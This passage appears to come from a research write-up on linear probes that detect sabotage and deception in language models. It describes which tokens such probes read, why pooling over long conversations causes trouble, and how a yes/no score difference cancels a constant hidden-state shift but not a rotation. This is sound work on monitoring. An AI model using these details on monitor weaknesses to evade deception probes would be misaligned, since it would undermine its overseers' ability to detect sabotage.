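A probe can avoid most of these pooling problems by reading only a part of the input that does not grow as the conversation gets longer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for sabotage and deception. Its simpler probes read only the last token before the end of a turn, and its larger ones read the final user message and the model's reply. Earlier messages add no scores to the pool, but the probe can use information from them only if the model has carried it forward to the tokens the probe reads, as in the retrieval tests.

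The same paper compares a probe's score when the model's answer starts with "Yes." with its score when the answer starts with "No." Subtracting one from the other removes any bias that the context adds to both. For a linear probe with weights $w$, a shift $c$ cancels out:

$$w \cdot (h_{\text{yes}} + c) - w \cdot (h_{\text{no}} + c) = w \cdot (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})$$

If longer conversations moved all hidden states by a similar amount, subtracting one hidden state from another would cancel the shift, and a probe trained on short conversations could still work. Subtraction would not correct a rotation, because the difference between the two hidden states would rotate too.
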